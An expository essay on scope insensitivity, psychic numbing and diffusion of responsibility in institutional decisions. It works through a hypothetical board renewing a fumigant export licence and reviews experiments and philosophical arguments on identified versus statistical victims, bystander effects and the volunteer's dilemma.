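# Scope insensitivity and diffusion of responsibility in institutional decisions with catastrophic outcomes

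## The question and the terms it needs

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for people's response to a harm to grow much more slowly than the number of people it affects. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several people share in an outcome and each feels less responsible for it or can be held less responsible. Psychologists, economists and political theorists have used these ideas to explain how a large organisation can accept severe harm to distant or unnamed people even though no one inside it intended any. There are rival explanations, and the choice between them matters for any safeguard that depends on officials acting on what they know, including human supervision of powerful AI systems.

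Suppose a government agency licenses the export of a cheap grain fumigant. The licence is up for renewal, and a board of eight officials must vote on it. The agency's analysts expect the fumigant to kill about ten of the roughly one million people abroad who will handle it over the next year, but nobody can tell which ten. The fumigant also saves a good deal of grain, and the firm that makes it employs people at home. All eight officials vote to renew the licence.

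### Four grades of intent

How to judge the eight depends on what they wanted and knew, so the judgement can differ even when the vote and the deaths are the same.

If the officials renew the licence because the importing country is hostile and they want its farm workers dead, they intend the harm. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person acts "purposely" with respect to a result when it is her conscious object to cause it.

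If the officials read the estimate and want the grain and the jobs, but hope that everyone lives, the harm is foreseen and accepted. The code divides such harm by probability. A person acts "knowingly" if she is aware that the result is practically certain, and "recklessly" if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. That division is hard to apply to deaths of this kind. Each handler runs a risk of 1 in 100,000, which an official could honestly call remote. But if the risks are independent, the chance that all million survive is about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. So the officials know that somebody will die, though they don't know this of any particular person.

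Many philosophers think it matters morally whether an agent intends a death or only foresees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the distinction with two bombers. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to break the enemy's will, while the tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees the same number of civilian deaths. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the tactical bomber may act permissibly, but they don't think a lack of intent is enough to excuse the harm. The good must also be large enough to offset the harm, and the agent must look for less harmful ways of achieving it. Michael Walzer adds that she must do so even at some risk or cost to herself. A board that never asked whether supplying masks would halve the deaths fails the second condition, even if it wished no one ill. Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1976 that people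 are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, which can mislead anyone judging a board after the event.

In a third version there is no estimate. Hospital reports of poisonings have sat in the agency's files for years, and no one has asked for them. The officials could have foreseen this harm. Their conduct corresponds to the code's "negligently", because they should have been aware of the risk and their failure was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Philosophers disagree about how much blame such ignorance deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the view, held by Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy among others, that ignorance is culpable only if it results from something the person did while believing it to be wrong. On that view, a board member is culpable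 only if she at some point declined to look while believing that she should. Opponents think it is enough that she had the capacity to notice. Zimmerman and Levy accept that people rarely refuse so knowingly, and that their view would therefore excuse much of what people are ordinarily blamed for. It would excuse even more in organisations, where a file can go unread for a decade without anyone deciding not to read it.

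In the last case, the fumigant breaks down in storage into a poison that no chemist has yet described, so no one could have known of the harm. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives the parallel of a hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* treats as plausible the principle that someone who did not know and could not have known is not to blame. This principle is harder to apply to an agency than to a single person. There are fairly natural limits to what one person could have known, but an agency's limits depend on which studies it chose to pay for.

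### Identified and statistical victims

The ten people who will die of the fumigant are statistical victims, counted as an expected number of deaths among people not yet known. Identified victims are particular people whom others know to be at risk. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1968) illustrated the difference with a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. He wrote that small donations for her would swamp the post office, but that "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks" if newspapers report that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more people will die preventable deaths.

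"Statistical" describes what people know when they make the decision, not the victims themselves, who will have names and families when they die. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) isolate a minimal sense of "identified" that covers victims who are already determined, even if nobody learns anything about them, including their names. It excludes victims whom chance or somebody's choice has yet to pick out.

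Small and Loewenstein set out four reasons, proposed by Karen Jenni and Loewenstein in 1997, why people respond more strongly to identified victims than to statistical ones. First, identified victims are more vivid. Second, they are certain to suffer without help, whereas a statistical victim is a probability, so saving an identified victim feels like averting a loss and saving a statistical one feels like making a gain. Third, people usually judge an identified victim's case after the misfortune, when questions of blame are sharper. Fourth, an identified victim is the whole of her own reference group, while a statistical death is a small fraction of a large population. The fumigant's victims are at a disadvantage in all four respects, because nobody can picture them, each is only a possibility, the vote comes before any of them falls ill, and they are ten in a million.

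Schelling wanted to value public spending that saves lives without asking what a life is worth, a question he thought too "awesome" for an economist. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces how he did it. He asked what reducing the probability of death is worth to the people who may die. Suppose cleaner air in a city of a million lowers each resident's risk of death by 1 in 500,000. The expected saving is two lives, but each resident gets only a small reduction in risk. If each would pay $10 for it, together they would pay $10 million for two expected lives, so the "value of a statistical life" is $5 million.

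Schelling's answer to "worth to whom?" is the people who may die. The fumigant board would find this hard to apply because those people are abroad. Unless the agency makes a special effort to ask them what their safety is worth to them, the board will have valuations only from people who run no risk.

### Elasticity

Suppose the analysts find a misplaced decimal point and raise their estimate from 10 deaths to 1,000. How much more should the licence trouble the board, and how much more will it? A simple formula keeps the two questions apart. Let the weight that someone gives to n deaths be

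v(n) = n^a

where a is a fixed number. The elasticity of a valuation is the percentage by which it changes when the size of the effect changes by one per cent. For this formula it works out as (dv/dn) × (n/v) = a·n^(a−1) × n/n^a = a, so the exponent is the elasticity, at every scale. Moving from 10 deaths to 1,000 multiplies the weight by 100^a.

| Elasticity a | Weight of 10 deaths | Weight of 1,000 deaths | How many times heavier |
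|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.33 | 2.1 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An elasticity of 1 is strict proportion, which follows from holding that each death matters as much as any other. At 0, the official objects to deaths but treats a thousand as no worse than ten. In the middle row, where a is 0.33, the larger toll weighs more, but each of the thousand people counts for about 1/22 as much as each of the ten. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* gives an exponent close to 0.33 for death tolls in war, 0.32, but it describes how large a toll seems to people, not what they would give up to prevent it.

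An agency's written analysis can have a different elasticity from its officials' feelings. If its economists multiply expected deaths by a fixed value per statistical life, the analysis has an elasticity of exactly 1, whatever the officials feel. How individuals feel therefore doesn't establish how their institution values lives, and the agency may not act on the analysis even when it is proportional.

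### The conditions of moral responsibility

On the usual account, an official is morally responsible for the deaths if her conduct helped cause them, if she knew or should have known that they might follow, and if she could have done otherwise. Theorists state these conditions slightly differently. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, require an autonomous choice, a causal contribution and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise, and they set the knowledge condition aside by assuming that everyone knows which outcomes follow from which combinations of acts. Beckers requires control and causation, and adds a condition on the agent's beliefs. He also treats responsibility for an outcome as necessary for blame but not sufficient.

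An organisation can weaken all three conditions, or at least supply a matching excuse for each. Thompson (2017) examines these excuses in *Designing Responsibility* and finds most of them poor.

Officials can deny that they causally contributed to an outcome by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This excuse relies on the ordinary test of a cause, that the outcome would not have happened without the act. When a motion needs five votes and passes eight to none, no single official's vote meets this test, because the motion would have passed without it. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one official, it works for each of the others, and then nobody did it. He amends the test so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Braham and van Hees reach a similar position by asking whether the act was a necessary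 element of a set of acts sufficient for the outcome. Any official's vote is necessary to a sufficient set made up of that vote and four others, so all eight votes are causes by this test.

The choice of test also affects what a dissenter has to do. As Beckers reads them, Braham and van Hees want an agent to minimise the probability that her own act causes the outcome. An official who expects to be outvoted seven to one can meet that standard by voting no. Beckers gives priority to the probability of the outcome itself, so the official would also have to ask whether anything else she could do, such as speaking to the minister, would have made the deaths less likely.

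Knowledge is the condition of responsibility that an organisation can weaken most, because it can leave the person who decides ignorant. The officials vote without having read the hospital reports, which only the analysts have read. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so a superior who arranges not to be told isn't excused. He doesn't require an executive to have foreseen a particular subordinate's error, only that she should have known errors of that kind were probable.

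Officials also say "I had no choice", but Thompson observes that they rarely mean it literally. They mean that somebody else chose the options. If the staff bring the board a licence that lapses at midnight, with no proposal for masks or a safer product, its eight members can do little except renew it or refuse. This limits their responsibility, but they are still responsible for which of the two they picked, and whoever let the paper arrive so late bears some responsibility too.

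### Four explanations

The first explanation of the board's vote is that people feel less per victim as the number of victims grows, so the officials are little more concerned by a forecast of 1,000 deaths than by a forecast of ten. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this weakening of feeling psychic numbing.

The second is that dividing a decision removes responsibility. When eight people vote and none is pivotal, meaning that changing any one vote alone would not change the outcome, each can regard the deaths as somebody else's doing or as nobody's.

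The third explanation is that organisations do not notice or name the harm. Routines and forms determine which matters officials consider. If no form has a place to record a death abroad, officials never get the chance to care about it or feel responsible for it.

The fourth is that the officials understand the estimate and choose the harm because they value the grain, the jobs or their own careers more than the lives of ten foreigners.

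These problems call for different remedies. Photographs of the victims might help if decision-makers don't feel the scale of the deaths, a single accountable official if responsibility is divided, and a new line on the form if the deaths are being overlooked. These remedies may not change the decision of a board that has already weighed the deaths.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same decision. A chairman who has already made his choice may welcome a form with no line for deaths, and seven colleagues to share the responsibility. Banzhaf's history describes a case where two of the explanations are close together, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson's team compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers and recommended using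 large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. One reason was that the team had given the aircrews' lives a weight of zero, since lives seemed impossible to quantify. This looks like a failure to count a harm, but somebody had thought of the crews, because one alternative version of the model minimised lives lost per unit of damage. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. In 1950 RAND's economist Jack Hirshleifer responded by proposing to give the crews' lives a dollar value in the calculation. He wrote that a man might cost $10,000 to replace, yet the Air Force might still rather lose $15,000 of machinery than lose him, and that planners should use the most it would sacrifice. He granted that lives and dollars were in many respects incommensurable, "but unfortunately the planners must compare them."

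## The view that large numbers fail to produce concern

Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, tries to explain how people who care about strangers can let very large numbers of them die. He begins with how much people will do for a single victim. When an 18-month-old girl, Jessica McClure, fell 22 feet down an abandoned well, rescuers worked for two and a half days to reach her while the world watched. Attempts to save a dog stranded on a drifting tanker had cost $48,000, and the US Coast Guard was prepared to spend more. Yet the same public and its leaders did little about one genocide after another. Slovic doesn't think that hard-heartedness, distance or bad presidents can explain this.

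Slovic attributes this failure to a lack of affect, the quick and often unconscious sense that something is good or bad. He argues that attention and mental images produce feelings, which move people to help. A death toll, unlike a child in a well, doesn't provide an image or hold attention. People can also reason that a thousand deaths are worse than ten. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Slovic thinks this slower reasoning should check intuition but usually does so laxly, so an official who knows that more deaths are worse may still act on feeling.

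### Why feeling flattens

Slovic takes the shape of the response from prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory's central value function relates how good or bad an outcome seems to the size of the gain or loss from a reference point, such as no deaths. The curve is steep near the reference point and flattens as gains or losses grow. The formula v(n) = n^a has this shape when a is between 0 and 1. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) recalls that when he first saw the curve, he ran to Tversky and told him it was terrible, because it meant that a life would lose value when other lives were also at risk.

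*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, which Slovic wrote with David Fetherstonhaugh and two others in 1997, compares an effort that cuts a disaster's death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 with one that cuts a toll from 99,000 to 98,000. Each saves 1,000 people. With an exponent of 0.33, the first is worth 2,000^0.33 − 1,000^0.33, or about 2.5, and the second is worth 99,000^0.33 − 98,000^0.33, or about 0.15. Saving the same number of lives is thus valued about seventeen times as much in the smaller disaster. This result assumes that an official thinks of both efforts as reducing a loss. An official who starts from zero and counts the people saved will value both at 1,000^0.33.

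Slovic thinks concern for lives follows such a curve because emotion works like the senses. In the nineteenth century E. H. Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it reaches a fixed percentage of the original. If that percentage were ten, people would notice one more death on top of ten, but on top of a thousand they would notice only if there were a hundred more. Gustav Fechner modelled the pattern with a logarithm, and S. S. Stevens later found that a power function, which has the same form as n^a, fit better. In some studies the exponent for brightness is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. An ear that can pick up a whisper can't respond in proportion to a roar, and people whose grief grew with every death would soon be unable to function. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term "psychic numbing" for the way rescue workers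 at Hiroshima turned off their feelings so they could keep working.

An article from the British Academy argues instead that people judge a death toll by comparing it with the tolls they usually see. Most deadly events kill few people, so an increase from 5 deaths to 50 moves a disaster above many others in size, while an increase from 5,000 to 50,000 moves it above hardly any. If this account is right, sensitivity to death tolls should differ between countries, depending on the disasters people there are used to.

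The curve seems less fixed than the comparison with eyes and ears suggests. The exponent of 0.32 for war deaths, which *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* reports from earlier experiments, rose to 0.99, or almost exact proportion, when the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of per war. Those were only judgements of size, but an agency could try the same change of unit at no cost.

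Slovic contrasts the flattening curve, which gives each further death less weight, with two curves that describe how people might value lives on reflection. The first is a straight line, with an elasticity of 1, that gives every death the same weight. The second bends upward because losses that threaten the survival of a community or a species are worse than their number alone would suggest. The two curves agree on ten deaths among a million fumigant handlers. If the handlers were the last few hundred speakers of a language, the second curve would give each further death more weight than the one before.

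### Grants and refugee camps

The best-known evidence for numbing in decisions comes from an experiment in the 1997 paper. Fetherstonhaugh and his colleagues asked 165 students at the University of Oregon to imagine chairing a charitable foundation. Three medical institutions each wanted $10 million for a new treatment, and the students wrote down the fewest lives each treatment would have to save in the next year to merit the money. The three diseases had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people the year before. About 65% of the students set a higher minimum for the deadlier diseases. The median answers are below, along with the value per life each implies, which is $10 million divided by the answer.

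| Deaths last year | Median minimum to be saved | Share of deaths | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% | $1,111 |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% | $167 |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% | $100 |

These students valued a life eleven times as much if the disease that threatened it was the least deadly of the three. Another 28% asked for the same number of lives for all three diseases. Their median was only 100, which implies $100,000 per life, so they also valued lives far more highly than the first group did.

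Numbed feeling may not explain the first group's answers. A treatment that saves 9,000 out of 290,000 people barely works, and someone deciding whether an institution deserves a grant might prefer to wait for a better one. Percentages are also easier to judge than counts. In a separate study that Slovic describes, students gave more support to an airport-safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives, or even 85%, than to one that would save 150 lives. He explains that 98% is obviously good, whereas people have no ready standard for judging 150.

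The paper's experiments on refugees address some of these doubts by holding the number of lives saved constant. Oregon students considered whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to camps in Zaire, where refugees from Rwanda were dying of a water-borne disease. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day at any of the camps. Apart from those who wrongly believed that it would save more people in the small camps, the students chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp held 11,000 people and 59% of the time when it held 250,000. Fear of riots or reinfection in a crowded camp does not easily explain this difference, because those dangers should have been greatest where almost nobody yet had clean water, and the students' preference for small camps was just as strong when 93% of the need was already met.

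Most of the effect disappeared when comparison was easy. The students in the grant experiment later saw all three treatments together and were told that they would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives. This time 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% by the proportion. People mostly go by the numbers when they can see two death tolls side by side, but the fumigant board is considering a single licence and has no second toll to compare.

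### When more victims get less help

Slovic points out that a flattening curve can't by itself explain why governments do nothing about a genocide. The curve never falls, which implies that a government that would make a great effort for one person would make at least as great an effort for 800,000. He proposes a second descriptive curve, in which concern is greatest for one victim, begins to fall at two and collapses at some larger number. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* makes the same distinction between compassion that flattens and compassion that declines.

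Under psychic numbing, total concern still rises with the death toll, even if slowly. Compassion fade requires a negative exponent a in the formula v(n) = n^a, so that total concern falls as the toll rises. A board would then be less troubled by a forecast of 1,000 deaths than by a forecast of ten.

The original finding that donations can fall as the number of victims rises comes from a study in Israel, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005). The researchers paid 153 students 20 shekels each for an unrelated task and then invited them to donate. Some read about one sick child and others about eight. In both cases the children would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, for a new drug. When the appeal gave names, ages and a photograph, students donated an average of 10.71 shekels for one child and 5.03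 for the group of eight. Without those details, they gave 6.59 for one child and 8.17 for eight, a difference that was not significant.

The students might have thought that eight families could find the money more easily than one, so Kogut and Ritov tested a new group with a sum for eight children that was eight times as large. These students, answering hypothetically, still offered more for the single child (38.62 shekels against 27.85). Kogut and Ritov attribute the difference to emotion, arguing that people see an individual as a coherent whole and can take one person's point of view more easily than a group's. In their companion paper, *The “Identified Victim” Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), a single child attracted significantly larger offers than an unidentified one only when the description included a picture.

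As with the grants, the result changed when students had to compare: asked to choose between one child and the other seven, 43 of 62 chose the seven. Giving fell only when the victims were pictured, so that fall is a poor guide to the fumigant board, whose victims are statistical. Kogut and Ritov's experiment is better evidence that a single pictured child moves people unusually strongly than that large numbers put them off. Even the effect of a single child is in doubt, since *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, a replication with 2,003 Americans, found people no more willing to give to a single identified victim than to an unidentified one.

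Slovic's own experiments bear on whether one victim's story makes people respond more to statistics. He and two colleagues gave people the chance to donate up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, some read figures about millions of hungry Africans, and some read both. Gifts to Rokia fell by more than 40% when the figures appeared beside her story, according to Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights*. The average gift fell to $1.43, not reliably different from the $1.14 that people gave after reading the figures alone. In a later study, Swedish students gave less to Rokia and a boy called Moussa together than to either child alone. Adding a photograph of one poisoned farm worker to the analysts' forecast might therefore do less for the other victims than its advocates hope.

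### How lives drop out of the decision

Officials rarely have only lives to consider. The fumigant board also has to consider grain and jobs, and a government that hears of a massacre abroad has to consider its soldiers, its budget and its voters. In *Countering the Prominence Effect*, Delaney and Slovic (2019) argue that people facing such conflicts often choose whatever best serves the aim that is easiest to justify, and neglect other aims they say they value instead of weighing them against it. Psychologists call this the prominence effect.

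Slovic found the prominence effect in the laboratory long before he applied it to governments. In one example, people choose between two gift packages. The first contains $30 in cash and a $15 store certificate. The second contains $20 in cash and a certificate large enough that the person choosing considers the two packages equal in value. Choices should therefore split roughly evenly, but most people take the package with more cash, because cash is the more important attribute and a choice based on it is easy to defend.

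*Valuing life* combines this effect with numbing. When a government learns of a massacre, the death toll arouses little feeling in officials, so their attention shifts to closer and more tangible concerns, such as the physical, financial or political drawbacks of intervening. National security is the easiest of these concerns to defend to the public and the legislature. Officials therefore compare their options on security, and staying out looks clearly better. The choice would have been painful if they had kept the lives in mind, but it becomes easy without anyone having to decide that foreigners' lives are worth little.

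Slovic's main case is Rwanda, where killers murdered about 800,000 people in 100 days in 1994. The world knew about the killing but failed to stop it. Two days after it began, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had satellite photographs of massacre sites. By 28 April, the charity Oxfam was calling the slaughter genocide, with 200,000 people already dead. Yet about a week earlier, the UN Security Council had cut its peacekeeping force in the country from 2,500 to 270. The force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, believed that 5,500 reinforcements could save tens of thousands of people if they came promptly. The reinforcements were only just arriving in mid-July, after rebels had driven out the government responsible.

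Slovic argues that fear of casualties can't fully explain governments' failure to intervene, because they also declined fairly safe measures, such as bombing the radio stations that were coordinating the killing. This is a good argument for numbing, since a government that felt the deaths keenly would surely take a low-risk step to prevent some of them. It is a weaker argument for prominence, because security gave officials little reason to reject a measure that posed little risk to their own country, unless they feared it would commit them to further steps.

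Large death tolls do not always produce indifference. The 2004 tsunami in South Asia drew more than $1 billion in private donations, which Slovic credits to vivid and intimate news coverage. In all of 2004, the American network ABC gave the genocide in Darfur 18 minutes of its nightly news, and CBS gave it three. This suggests that images affect concern more than the number of deaths does. Gregory and Slovic (2017), in *Decision Making to Prevent Genocide*, suggest that images of children after chemical attacks in Syria may have prompted an American military response that years of rising death tolls had not.

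By 2016 Slovic had concluded that numbing alone couldn't explain failures to intervene. He told a meeting on national security that top decision-makers who were well informed and "not numbed" still chose not to intervene. On this account, officials feel the deaths but neglect them because another aim is easier to defend. More photographs wouldn't do much to change such officials' decisions. Gregory and Slovic recommend a table with a column for each option and a row for each value at stake, including lives, so that anyone comparing the options has to see how each would affect every value. They acknowledge that they have little direct experience of how officials in Washington make these decisions.

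Delaney and Slovic likewise present prominence in government as a hypothesis. They think leaders who neglect distant lives are probably unaware of doing so, mainly because what leaders do differs from what they say. President Obama called preventing mass atrocities a core moral responsibility of the United States. In 2013, with some 80,000 people dead in Syria, he acknowledged the humanitarian interests there but said that his "bottom line" had to be America's security. Prominence could explain this, but Obama could equally have considered both aims and ranked security first. The Reagan administration's support for Iraq looks still more deliberate. Slovic writes that special interests, profit and politics led the administration to side with Saddam Hussein while Iraq was destroying its rural Kurdish population. Distinguishing prominence from a considered ranking would require knowing whether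 the same officials would choose differently after weighing the lives explicitly.

### Should the numbers count?

Slovic calls the flattening curve a mistake, which assumes that concern should grow with the number of lives. The 1997 paper states this assumption directly, saying that in most circumstances "a life is a life", however many others are at risk. Some philosophers reject the idea that lives can be added together in this way.

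In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagined having a supply of a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. He reasoned that a death is a loss to the person who dies. Each of the five would lose the same thing as the one, and nobody would suffer the sum of five deaths, so he saw no reason for the sum to decide the matter.

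Frances Kamm developed a well-known reply to Taurek, which T. M. Scanlon took up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It is meant to show that numbers count without adding people's losses together. When a rescuer must choose between one person and another, tossing a coin treats them equally. If a third person joins one side and she still tosses a coin, she acts exactly as she would have without him, and he can object that his life has made no difference to her decision. A follower of Taurek can answer that the newcomer did make a difference, because he now has the same even chance of rescue as the others. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough.

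Taurek's argument is a weak defense of the people in these experiments. It concerns a choice between saving some people and saving others, whereas the fumigant board weighs lives against grain and jobs. It also gives no reason to do less for eight people than for one. In Kogut and Ritov's first experiment, the single child was also one of the eight, so a successful appeal for the group would have saved that child and seven others. The students also didn't appear to object to counting on principle, since most chose the larger group once they had to compare.

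Other philosophers defend some priority for identified people because they think a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. Johann Frick defends such a view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). A trapped miner faces almost certain death, while each of a million people exposed to a pollutant may face only a tiny risk. On this view, none of the million has a complaint as strong as the miner's, even if the pollutant will kill more people than the mine. Critics reply that someone among the million will die just as surely as the miner, and that not knowing who is a poor reason to give that person less weight.

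If Frick's approach is right, the board may give ten unknown handlers less weight than ten named ones, but it must not dismiss the analysts' correction from 10 deaths to 1,000. Among the same million handlers, that correction raises each person's risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and if complaints grow in proportion to risk, every handler's complaint becomes a hundred times as strong. If the toll had instead risen because a hundred times as many people were using the fumigant at the old risk, no individual's complaint would be any stronger, and the approach would need a further principle to explain why the extra deaths matter.

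## The view that dividing a decision removes responsibility

Even if all eight officials on the fumigant board feel the ten deaths keenly, they may still renew the licence if each leaves responsibility for the deaths to the other seven. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

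In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) contrasts that problem with the older problem of "dirty hands", in which an official may have to do things in public life that would be wrong in private life. Philosophers who write about dirty hands tend to picture one troubled leader who gathers the facts and decides alone. Thompson thinks this picture hides how governments work.

A decade earlier, the political theorist Hannah Arendt had described much the same condition from the perspective of the governed. In a 1969 essay for The New York Review of Books, she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". She wrote that citizens under a fully developed bureaucracy can find no one to argue with or bring a grievance to, and she called the result "a tyranny without a tyrant". Thompson is less bleak and thinks a closer look will often find particular people who are responsible. He rejects both of the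 usual responses, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole.

The problem of many hands involves a psychological claim, which experiments can test, and a moral one, which they cannot settle. Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that people who share in a harm are less likely to see that they bear some responsibility for it, and that others are less likely to hold them responsible. His moral claim is that individual blame will not account for all of the harm, even after investigators have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, because a disaster can exceed the sum of what individuals did.

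### Bystanders

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 witnesses had watched and none had called the police, an account that later researchers have questioned. Commentators blamed apathy and city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suggested that the witnesses might have failed to help because there were so many of them. When other people are watching, each witness feels less pressure to help, expects a smaller share of any blame, and can assume that somebody else has already called.

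Darley and Latané tested this on students at New York University, who sat alone in small rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and every voice except the participant's own was a recording. One speaker, who had earlier mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to choke and beg for help. The participant could not tell how anyone else was responding. The researchers varied the number of other people she believed were listening and timed how long she took to leave her room and report the seizure.

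| Bystanders, including the participant | Participants tested | Reported before the victim's microphone cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from Darley and Latané. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, at least one helps with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. By the time the microphone cut out, about two minutes into the seizure, the larger number of potential helpers had almost exactly offset each one's reluctance. The delay could still have mattered to someone choking. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had reported the seizure, but none of the participants who believed four others were listening had.

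The participants who failed to report the seizure seemed distressed. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. If anything, they seemed more upset than those who had gone for help. Psychic numbing can't explain their inaction, since they felt the harm. It is less clear that they felt less responsible. Darley and Latané infer this from how slowly people acted, but participants who knew that others were listening said it had made no difference to them.

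*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that each person is less likely to help when others are present. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation. It was smaller when the bystanders knew each other. It was also smaller when the emergency looked dangerous, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to people recognising danger quickly and clearly. The fumigant board's members know each other, which should make them readier to act, but a forecast of ten deaths in an appendix doesn't look much like an emergency.

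Most of these studies do not show how often a victim in a real crowd gets help from anyone. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, watched 219 surveillance recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. On average, though, fewer than four of the roughly sixteen bystanders intervened, so each may still have been quite reluctant to help. The researchers counted everyone except the two original parties as a bystander, including the parties' friends, and counted a calming gesture as an intervention. People in a street can also see whether anyone has stepped in yet, which Darley and Latané's students could not.

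A victim in the street needs only one helper, but stopping the licence takes at least four of the eight officials, because renewal needs five votes. The street recordings are therefore a better guide to things that one official can do alone, such as asking the analysts whether masks would halve the deaths.

### The volunteer's dilemma

All eight officials might want someone to ask about masks but prefer that a colleague do it, because the question would annoy the chairman. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this kind of situation the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. A person on her own will always act, because b − c is greater than zero. In a group, each person does best if someone else acts.

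If the members cannot agree on who should act, game theorists look for an equilibrium in which everyone acts with the same probability and nobody can gain by changing it. Let q be the probability that a given member does nothing. Acting brings her b − c for certain. Doing nothing brings her b unless the other n − 1 members also do nothing, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. She will leave her choice to chance only if the two are equal:

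b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that no one acts is q^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

Suppose the cost of volunteering is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2). With two people, each does nothing 20% of the time, and the chance that neither acts is 0.2², or 4%. With ten people, each does nothing about 84% of the time, and the chance that no one acts is 0.2^(10/9), or about 17%. Adding eight people who all want the same thing makes failure about four times as likely. As the group grows further, the chance of failure approaches 20% but never exceeds it, so even a very large group usually gets a volunteer if the cost is small relative to the benefit.

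Diekmann's model assumes that everyone cares enough to act if alone, which overestimates most groups. Campos-Mercade (2022), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, tested a model in which a good outcome needs only one person to make a sacrifice. If most individuals are moral, the good outcome is more likely when one person decides alone. If most are immoral, it is more likely in a group, because a group has more chances to include an exception. For example, if only one official in ten would ask about masks, even with colleagues present, a board of eight would have a 57% chance of including such a person, compared with 10% for an official deciding alone.

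### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which any one person can cause the harm but nobody can prevent it alone. Their 252 participants, mostly students, saw a picture of a mouse and a video of mice dying as gas filled their cage. The 124 people in the individual condition each chose whether to save one healthy young mouse and receive nothing extra, or have it killed and receive €10.

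The other 128 people formed 16 groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Members chose privately and at the same time, and anyone who chose to kill received €10 whatever the others did. If even one member chose to kill, all eight mice died, so turning down the money saved them only if the other seven members did the same.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, and every group's mice died. The difference between the two percentages was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

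The rule explains most of that last result. If group members had refused as often as people deciding alone (54%), the chance of all eight members of a group refusing would have been 0.54^8, or about 0.7%. Nearly all the mice would therefore have died even if being in a group had not changed anyone's behavior.

The change in individual behaviour, from 46.0% to 58.6%, could matter more under majority rule. If each of eight officials on a board independently favoured a harm with a probability of 46.0%, at least five would favour it 28% of the time. At 58.6%, they would do so 56% of the time, so a fairly small change in each member would double how often the board does harm. These figures are only illustrative, because people might behave differently under a majority vote, which changes their chance of affecting the outcome.

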